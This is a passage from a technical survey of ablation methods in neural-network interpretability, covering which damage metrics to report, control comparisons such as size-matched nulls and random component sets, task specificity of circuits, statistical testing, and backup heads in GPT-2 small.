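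| | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Loss | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence | 5 → 3 | 99.3% → 95.3% | 0.007 → 0.049 | Mary → Mary |
| Hard sentence | 1 → −1 | 73.1% → 26.9% | 0.313 → 1.313 | Mary → John |

The head does the same thing in both sentences, but only the logit difference shows this. The probability falls by 4 points in one sentence and 46 in the other, and accuracy changes only in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can raise a logit by a fixed amount more easily than it can a probability. Accuracy is especially risky when many components each contribute a little, because only the one that happens to push the answer past the threshold gets credit.

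The logit difference also misses some effects of ablation. Ablating a head that raises the scores of all names equally leaves "Mary" minus "John" unchanged, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between names but misleading for studying how it completes the sentence. The difference can also shrink either because the right answer's score fell or because the wrong answer's score rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two scores separately. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports probabilities alongside logits. Probabilities show how the answers compare with the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales.

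Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so measuring damage by probability can miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the IOI task. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes a search for them that ran the model on altered sentences, in which the other name was correct, and restored one head's original output at a time. The search flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Restoring a harmful head should lower the probability of the original name, but that probability averaged only 0.03 on the altered sentences. To be flagged, a head had to lower it by more than 0.027, which is nearly all of it. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. The search found both heads when it used the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

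Loss and divergence are more closely related than they look. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact network's probabilities p and the ablated network's probabilities q is

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

summed over all possible answers y. If the right answers really occurred with the frequencies in p, this would equal the expected rise in loss. The two measures therefore disagree only where the intact network's probabilities are wrong. Divergence is the better guide to whether a component does anything, and loss to whether it helps.

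### The dispute over selective units

An average over inputs can hide severe damage to a few of them, and this caused a dispute about selective units, which respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. Researchers had long singled out such units for study. Morcos and colleagues, in the course of their work on memorisation, tested whether selective units are in fact more important. They defined a unit's selectivity as

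(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then zeroed each unit and measured the change in test loss.

A unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from ablating it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network for reading handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Pooling the layers may also have contributed. Selectivity rose with depth in these networks while the damage from ablation fell, which would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer.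 Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might actually harm a network, and that trying to understand networks through them might be misleading. They cautioned that they had tested only selectivity for classes, not for features such as textures or shapes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They studied an AlexNet image classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on the class "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

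The test set had 200 images of each of the 365 scene classes, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. The drop in bedroom accuracy adds another 0.04 points. Together, the two classes account for about half of the overall fall of 0.2 points.

Many units behaved like the bed unit. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on the waterfall class, after the removal of a unit that responded to waterfalls. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most damaging units for a given class, accuracy on that class fell by 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

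A large maximum drop in class accuracy doesn't prove that a unit is specialised, because one of the 365 classes has to come out worst even if the ablation does its damage haphazardly. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared units with random directions, which they removed by applying a random rotation to the layer's activations, zeroing one coordinate, and reversing the rotation. The largest class drops were smaller for random directions than for units, which suggests that the units are specialised.

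Selectivity predicted this kind of damage reasonably well. Removing more selective units caused larger drops in the worst-hit class but less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Given a unit's selectivity for each class, a simple classifier identified the worst-hit class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

Both results hold because one concerns the amount of damage and the other its distribution across classes. Overall accuracy falls by the same amount whether removing a unit lowers accuracy by 23 points on one class or by 0.06 points on every class, but only a unit of the first kind is specialised. Morcos and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, but loss is also an average over images, so it dilutes damage to one class in the same way. Their correlations still hold, but their suggestion that selective units are misleading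 to study looks much weaker, since removing the bed unit clearly makes the network worse at recognising bedrooms.

The effect of removing selective units also depends on their depth in the network and the stage of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed growing numbers of units from ResNet-50, a deep image classifier. Removing the most selective units first did less damage to overall accuracy than removing units at random in the early and middle parts of the network, but more damage in the last part, which feeds the final decision. In two of the three earlier parts, selective units mattered more during the first few passes through the training data than they did later. Discouraging selectivity from the start of training made the finished network perform significantly worse, but discouraging it from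 the fifth pass onwards made little difference. So the selective units in the early layers of a finished network may be largely left over from early training, when the network depended on them.

### Uneven damage from pruning

Damage can also concentrate on examples that have no class in common. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) looked for texts on which pruned and unpruned language models disagree. They trained 30 copies of each model with different random starting weights, took a majority vote among the pruned copies and another among the unpruned ones, and selected the texts where the two votes differed. Voting removes much of the disagreement that would arise between any two training runs.

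One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "There is a woman painting" follows from "A woman is painting a mural of a woman's face", and the unpruned model classified the pair correctly, but a pruned one classified the two as contradictory. Pruning half the weights of BERT, an early transformer, with the least damaging method changed the majority answer on 5% of the sentence pairs in this task and on 10% of film reviews.

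Accuracy fell much further on these texts than on the whole test set, partly because they were chosen as the texts on which the majority answer changed. They also tended to be longer and to contain harder words, and they included a large share of the examples with the most influence on training, up to 80–100% of the most influential group for BERT. A small fall in average accuracy can therefore come mostly from the difficult cases. However, these models could adapt to the loss of their weights through training or fine-tuning, so ablation without retraining might affect different texts.

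A simpler check is to count flips, the predictions that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Tropeano and colleagues credit this measure to Dutta and colleagues (2024). If an ablation turns 50 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, although nearly a tenth of the answers have changed.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

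Some neurons hardly affect which answer a language model ranks first, but do affect how confident it is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies these entropy neurons, named after the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. They are in the last MLP block and have unusually large output weights, yet add almost nothing to the logits directly. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

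Entropy neurons work through the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. The matrix that turns the stream into logits maps a few directions almost to zero (about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 small), and entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output makes the stream larger, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. The matrix then removes what the neurons wrote, and all the logits shrink together.

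For example, suppose that such a neuron doubles the divisor, so that a model gives three possible answers logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the neuron and 4, 2 and 0 without it. Ablating the neuron changes the probabilities from 67%, 24% and 9% to 87%, 12% and 2%. The order stays the same, so accuracy and rank don't change. The logit difference between the first two answers doubles from 1 to 2, which could give the false impression that the neuron was suppressing the first answer in particular. The loss falls by 0.26 when the first answer is right and rises by 1.74 when the third is right. If the first is right 87% of the time and the third 13%, these changes nearly cancel, so the ablation loss gap is close to zero. The divergence is 0.16.

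Stolfo and colleagues avoided the cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss. They call this the total effect of neuron i:

TE(i) = E |loss with neuron i at its mean − loss of the intact model|.

The direct effect, DE(i), uses the same formula but holds LayerNorm's divisor at its value in the intact model. The neuron can then still change the logits by what it writes, but not by rescaling everything else. The fraction 1 − DE(i)/TE(i) is the share of the total effect that depends on the rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small. The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases only a small fraction of it. They found similar neurons in several other model families, including in Llama 2 7B.

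If this account is right, the neurons should have no effect in a model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues tested this in 2025 using such models, which they had built. They identified the same three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, in a version without LayerNorm, and in a control that had the same amount of further training but kept LayerNorm. Setting each neuron to its mean changed the loss noticeably in the original and not at all in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was also much weaker in the control, so the further training accounts for part of the decline, but the effect disappeared completely only in the version without LayerNorm.

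The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the typical mismatch between its confidence and accuracy was 0.034, compared with about 0.02. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

### Removing layers: multiple choice, mathematics and code

Engineers who remove whole layers to shrink a language model often check the result on multiple-choice benchmarks. The model usually doesn't write an answer in these tests. Instead, the experimenter counts the option it gives the highest probability as its answer. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and scored them on MMLU using both option probabilities and written answers. Only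 the first few layers mattered when the models were scored by option probabilities, but removing middle and later layers also caused substantial drops when they had to write out their answers. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, removing one layer could lower Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

This is partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it solves a ten-step problem about 90% of the time. If an ablation lowers the rate per step to 90%, accuracy on a one-step test falls by 9 points, while success on the ten-step problem falls to about 35%.

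The measured damage depends on the type of task as well as on whether the model must generate text. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested only generated text. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores in mathematics and programming but mostly left news summaries about as good as before. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports a similar contrast between mathematics and factual recall. Removing critical layers lowered performance on mathematics by 60–80%, while removing the most important layer for trivia questions lowered performance on them by 10–30%.

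A model may score low on written mathematics because it can no longer calculate or because it can no longer write coherent text. To distinguish the two, Shrestha and colleagues used questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", for which the model only had to give the right digit as its next token. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered accuracy on these questions too, so the removal had damaged the model's arithmetic. One pruned model wrote a fluent solution to a word problem but calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

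They also measured how often the models repeated themselves, which revealed damage that the task scores missed, and vice versa. Around the layers whose removal most reduced mathematics and programming scores, Qwen and Llama still produced largely normal text. Removing layer 24 of Mistral sharply increased repetition, but the scores held up because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

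Without such checks, even a very large effect is hard to interpret. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a single attention head reduced one model's GSM8K score from 60.4% to 2.6%. The paper draws no conclusion from this drop, partly because the experiment did not distinguish failed reasoning from answers in an unusable format.

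Loss on ordinary text is also an incomplete measure of damage. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) compares two methods of choosing four layers to remove. The method that left the model with the lower loss also left it with the lower average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks, 65.1% against 68.2%. In Llama 2 7B, removing a single layer raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 31 layers tested. Each of those layers looks dispensable by this measure, but it would be risky to conclude that the model could do mathematics equally well without it.

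### Which measures to report together

Most of these measures come from the same run of the network, so reporting several takes little extra work. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many of them and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. This is good advice for narrow tasks such as IOI, where there is an obvious wrong answer to compare with, provided the report also gives the two logits separately.

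For general text or classification, the most useful pair of measures is the loss gap against true labels and the divergence from the intact network's predictions. If the divergence is large and the loss gap is small, the ablation changed the predictions without making them worse on average. The change in entropy and the share of inputs with a new top answer help to explain why. A large change in entropy with few new top answers suggests that the ablation mainly changed the network's confidence, while many new top answers suggest that better predictions on some inputs offset worse ones on others.

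Experimenters who report accuracy should also report how many predictions changed from right to wrong, how many changed from wrong to right, and how much accuracy dropped in each class. To avoid exaggerating the worst drop, they can identify the worst-hit class on one half of the test data and measure its drop on the other half.

A model that writes text also needs a test that requires multi-step written answers. The results should include the share of answers in a usable format and the score on a one-token test of the same skill. If the model passes the one-token test but its written answers are wrong, the likely causes are formatting, rambling or small errors that accumulate. If it fails both, the ablation has probably damaged the skill itself.

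## Checking that the damage comes from what was removed

Performance can fall after an ablation for reasons other than the loss of the component's own computation. Any disturbance of the same size at the same place might have done as much harm, so experimenters compare the ablation with a scrambled disturbance of equal size. Losing any other components with the same capacity might also have done as much harm, so they compare it with the removal of a matched random set. The component may also serve every task, in which case experimenters can learn little from the damage about the task under study. To test for this, they compare the ablation with the removal of components chosen for a different task.

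None of these controls helps if the code removes the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for GPT-2 small. Each attention layer computes a vector for each of its 12 heads, joins the vectors end to end, and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution. Huang compared this with zeroing the slice before the mixing, on a task that required the model to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of ablating the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (a correlation of 0.057), and the five most important heads in one version were all different from those in the other.

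### Disturbances of the same size

Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its average x̄, which is the same as adding a disturbance Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) asked how much of the damage any disturbance of that size would cause. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches in order while updating a running state.

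Their main control, the shuffled null, adds the same numbers in a different order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), the shuffled version might be (0, 2, 3, −1). Both have length √14 and enter the network at the same point, but the order of the shuffled numbers has nothing to do with what the block computed. A further control, the sign-flip null, keeps every number in its place and reverses the sign of about half of them, giving for instance (3, 1, 0, −2). Kousar and Zia define the content effect of a block as

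C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation,

in percentage points. A positive C means that the real ablation does more harm than a scrambled disturbance of equal size.

The test used all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In MambaVision-T, which has 12 such blocks, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but the shuffled nulls at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points on average, and the sign-flip nulls by 1.35. In an ordinary ablation study, this block would count as the most important in the model. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016.

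Kousar and Zia also ran the test on two classifiers that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that it could detect a content effect.

| Model | Average damage from removing one block (points) | Largest excess of real over null damage (points) | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 0.91 |

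The content share measures content effects relative to damage, because a block whose removal does 0.1 points of damage can hardly have a content effect of 4. It is √(ΣC²/Σd²), corrected for sampling noise, where C is a block's content effect, d is the damage from removing the block, and the sums run over all blocks. A share of 0 means that the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and a share of 1 means that the content effects are as large as the damage. MambaVision-T's share is similar to Swin-T's, while DeiT-Small's differs from both. MambaVision's blocks are unusual mainly in how little damage removing each one does.

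The shuffled null adds noise to a block's output without taking that output away. If the null and the real ablation do equal damage, removing the block is no more harmful than adding noise of the same size, but the network may still depend on the block. A tie does undermine the ranking of blocks by damage, because that ranking partly reflects how sensitive each position is. Two blocks in MambaVision-T received disturbances of about the same size relative to the residual stream, yet removing one did 0.58 points of damage and removing the other did 0.08. The more sensitive positions held attention blocks, but these always follow the Mamba blocks within a stage of the network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of block type from that of position.

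A null can also be too damaging. Shuffling the disturbance in DeiT-Small's first layer caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones. The sign-flip null is a useful check because it avoids this, but it can be too mild, since it is identical to the real ablation in about half of the channels.

The near-tie in MambaVision-T also depends on the images. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to the images, removing some of the early Mamba blocks did up to 4.1 points more damage than the nulls.

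Content mattered much more when they removed whole groups of blocks. Removing all six Mamba blocks of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing all six attention blocks lowered it by 20.6. Across three sizes of MambaVision, removing every block of one type did between 3.7 and 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each block alone, which can happen when components are redundant.

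A fair null for a group of blocks has to preserve how the disturbances line up. Two disturbances of length 1 add up to a length of 2 if they point in the same direction, but only √2 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each block separately destroys any alignment, so Kousar and Zia also applied the same shuffle to all the blocks in a stage. These aligned nulls did 1.4 to 2.5 times the damage of the corresponding single nulls, well short of the real ablations. So the blocks carry information that the network needs, although removing them one at a time hardly reveals it.

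### Sets with the same capacity

Removing any 20 components from a language model will usually make it perform worse. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much more damage it does to remove the components that seem important. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components they kept for at least half of the examples.

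They then zeroed the circuit and, separately, a random set drawn from the rest of the model with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = [accuracy(random set removed) − accuracy(circuit removed)] / accuracy(intact).

Suppose the intact model scores 80%, the model without the random set 70%, and the model without the circuit 30%. Removing the circuit lowers the score by 50 points, but removing a comparable random set lowers it by 10, so the necessity is the remaining 40 points divided by the intact score of 80, or 0.5. Necessity was clearly positive for five of the six tasks. It was low for Boolean logic, even though the same components recurred across that task's examples, so a component can recur without being needed.

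A matched control set is sometimes hard to find. In the two Gemma models, one of the two methods for estimating importance produced circuits that were more than 90% MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit that uses around 20 of them leaves too few for a matched control.

Matching the number and type of components also doesn't account for their depth. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, drew random heads from the same layers as the heads under test. On one task, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, removing five selected heads from OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by 81 points. Removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so the 81-point drop is not decisive on its own. The selected heads were in the first layer, where damage to input processing affects everything later.

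One random draw is not enough, because results vary so much between draws. In the same model, Xu ablated five heads that seemed to help with IOI, and accuracy fell by 32 points. Ablating a first random set from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu described the contrast as "essentially infinite". Over ten draws, ablating random sets lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Ablating the selected heads still did nearly five times as much damage as this average, but the contrast was much smaller than the first draw suggested. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this comparison into a formal test, which a circuit passes if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit in at least a chosen share of draws.

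### Damage to other tasks

A component can pass both of these controls and still have no special connection to the task, since a part that every task needs will do more damage than a random one. Li and Subramani tested for this by removing the circuits of other tasks. If Δ(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit of task B, the specificity gap of task A is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B.

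A gap near zero means that performance on task A drops about as much when another task's circuit is removed as when task A's own circuit is removed. Another task's circuit is a stricter control than a random set of components because its components also matter for some task.

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and blocks. They estimated importance using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). Both methods score all components at once rather than removing each in turn. In the table, reuse is the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

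| Unit | Method | Median reuse across examples | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Whole heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example but are hardly specific to a task. Neurons are task-specific but rarely recur. The gaps for heads and blocks are low because circuits for different tasks share many of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits found by EAP-IG shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the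 same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

Both levels had exceptions. Removing the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. But removing the neurons selected for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

Huang's study shows how a strong effect can fail this test. After correcting the code, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 per head, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect. But removing the five heads also damaged arithmetic, where the change could be measured only in log-probability because GPT-2 small gets no answers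 right. The effect on copying exceeded the effect on arithmetic by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a repeat with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, which about 27% of random sets matched. The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is little evidence that their effect is specific to it.

### Do neurons form modules?

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that neurons rarely recur. Han and colleagues grouped 46 tasks into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated importance, replaced those neurons' activations, and measured the effect on the other tasks. Accuracy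 fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast was strongest for language and weakest for physical and social reasoning, where accuracy fell about four times as much within the domain as outside it.

Both studies find that removing a task's neurons does little harm to unrelated tasks. Han and colleagues also offer a likely reason why the damage from removing a whole MLP block is not specific to one task. The neurons for different domains were largely distinct but concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so removing an MLP block from one of those layers would remove neurons for several domains.

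The studies differ in how they decide which neurons belong to a task. Li and Subramani counted the examples in which a neuron ranked highly, while Han and colleagues added up its scores over all examples. Under Han and colleagues' method, a neuron that scores 10 on 30% of examples and 0 on the rest outranks one that scores 2 on every example, because its average is 3. But it matters in too few examples to meet Li and Subramani's threshold of half. Both results could therefore be true if a domain has its own pool of neurons and each example uses a different part of it, but Han and colleagues did not measure how often neurons recur across examples. Their models were also at least six times larger, and neurons might recur more in large models.

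Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the finer grouping probably doesn't come from the wording of the tasks alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stricter version of this control, which is to run the same analysis on a network with randomised weights. Any structure that also appears there cannot be a product of training. For ablation, this requires a measure such as divergence, because a random network has no accuracy to lose.

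### Specific damage and function

Even damage confined to one task may reveal little about what a component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. They removed transistors one at a time from a simulation of the chip and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, which might wrongly suggest that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors" dedicated to that game.

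The processor has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and removing it stops any game that needs that operation. If the test included more games, many of the transistors that seem specific to one game would probably turn out to be needed by several. A specificity gap has the same limitation, because it depends on which other tasks the experimenter includes. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game.

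Their argument is about function, and it doesn't weaken the evidence that a component is necessary. The Donkey Kong transistors are necessary for starting the game on that chip. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) defends lesion studies on this ground. A brain scan shows which regions are active during a task, but only damage shows which ones the task requires.

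Knowing where a model stores a fact is also a poor guide to changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the words naming the subject, such as "Paris", then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP block, to make the model give a false answer.

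Tracing effects barely predicted how well edits worked, although edits should work best in the layers with the largest effects if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

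These figures somewhat exaggerate the point, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They got similar results when they located facts by zero ablation. They suggest that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, the layers that carry a fact need not be the ones where it is easiest to change.

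How much localisation matters may depend on the editing method. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that ROME loses only a little performance without localisation, while the paper's own method, which edits selected neurons, loses more.

### Statistical practice

Most of these comparisons involve small differences, and the simplest way to measure them precisely is to run both versions of the network on the same inputs. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy on 1,000 images from 80% to 77%. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 images, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. If they came from the same images, the experimenter can count how many answers changed in each direction. If 50 changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, McNemar's test gives the probability of such an imbalance when both directions are equally likely. The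 statistic is (50 − 20)²/(50 + 20) = 12.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0003.

Kousar and Zia used a paired bootstrap to estimate a range for the size of the content effect. They drew images at random with replacement until they had a new sample of the original size, recalculated the effect, and repeated this 2,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For each image drawn, they kept the results under the real ablation, the null and the intact model together, which preserves the benefit of pairing.

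Resampling images does not account for the variation between random controls, so an experimenter also needs several random controls. For the first block of Swin-T, a single shuffle gave a content effect of +1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was +0.32. Variation between training runs also adds uncertainty, which Kousar and Zia could not measure because MambaVision's developers had released only one trained network of each size.

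Testing many components produces false alarms. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about seven. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The Holm correction is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

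Such thresholds also determine how many random controls are needed. If none of B random sets does as much damage as the component, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 1,000 sets cannot give a value below about 0.001. Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads requires at least 2,879 random sets. Huang avoided this by choosing five heads on half of the data and testing them together once on the other half.

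A claim that an ablation has no effect needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. The experimenter decides in advance which effects are too small to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the measured effect lies within that margin. Kousar and Zia set their margin at ±0.10 points after a pilot run, partly because different shuffles of the same block varied by about that much. The interval for the average content effect in MambaVision-T was well within this margin.

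Individual blocks can fail even when the average passes, because positive and negative effects cancel. In DeiT-Small, the average content effect was only −0.11 points, even though individual layers had large effects in both directions. The margin should also be small compared with the damage. In MambaVision-T it was about 30% of the average damage from removing one block, which is rather wide.

Finally, ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the experimenter fixes the number of inputs beforehand. Someone who checks the result after every hundred prompts and stops when it looks good has many chances to stop on a misleading result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously at every sample size. For a score between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval after n inputs extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) either side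 of the average, where δ is the permitted chance of error. The simplest confidence sequence replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller chances of error add up to exactly δ over every possible n, so the experimenter can check the result as often as they like.

The drawback is a wider interval. With 2,000 inputs and a 5% chance of error, it extends 0.070 on either side instead of 0.030. A more elaborate version of the interval is narrower when the scores vary little. Asiaee used both versions to test how much of GPT-2 small's performance on IOI returned after restoring 13 attention heads in a run on altered prompts. Showing that the average recovery was at least 90% took 1,875 prompts with the simple version and 102 with the elaborate one.

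## Removing components together to expose backups

The controls above guard against overestimating a component's importance. Ablation can also underestimate it, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case where either of two components is enough. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two values, u and v, and both equal 1. Setting only one to zero leaves the output at 1, so each gets an importance score of zero, but setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

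The single scores leave out the interaction, which is the damage from removing both components minus the damage from removing each alone:

I(u, v) = Δ(u, v) − Δ(u) − Δ(v).

Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Other ways of combining the same two values give different results:

| Output of the network | Damage without u | Damage without v | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of u and v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
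| u + v | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Smaller of u and v | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction suggests that the components can stand in for each other, while a negative interaction suggests that the network relies on having both. The interaction also depends on the metric. If two heads each contribute 1 to a logit difference of 1.5, removing either leaves 0.5 and removing both leaves −0.5. The interaction is zero in logits but 1 in accuracy, because only removing both makes the answer wrong. A positive interaction in accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of a backup.

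### Name-movers and their backups

GPT-2 small has a well-known case of this on the IOI task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed includes three name-mover heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the indirect object and copy its name into the prediction. When Wang and colleagues removed these heads, others took over much of the work, and they listed eight of them as backup name-movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the logit difference falls from its intact value of 2.57 when they zero each group:

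| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each alone | Drop from removing all together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone, whereas the damage from removing a random set of the same size roughly equals that sum. Removing the two groups separately does damage of 0.28 and 0.30, while removing both does 1.30. The interaction is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so more than half of the damage appears only when both groups are missing. Kousar and Zia found similar behavior when they removed blocks of MambaVision in groups.

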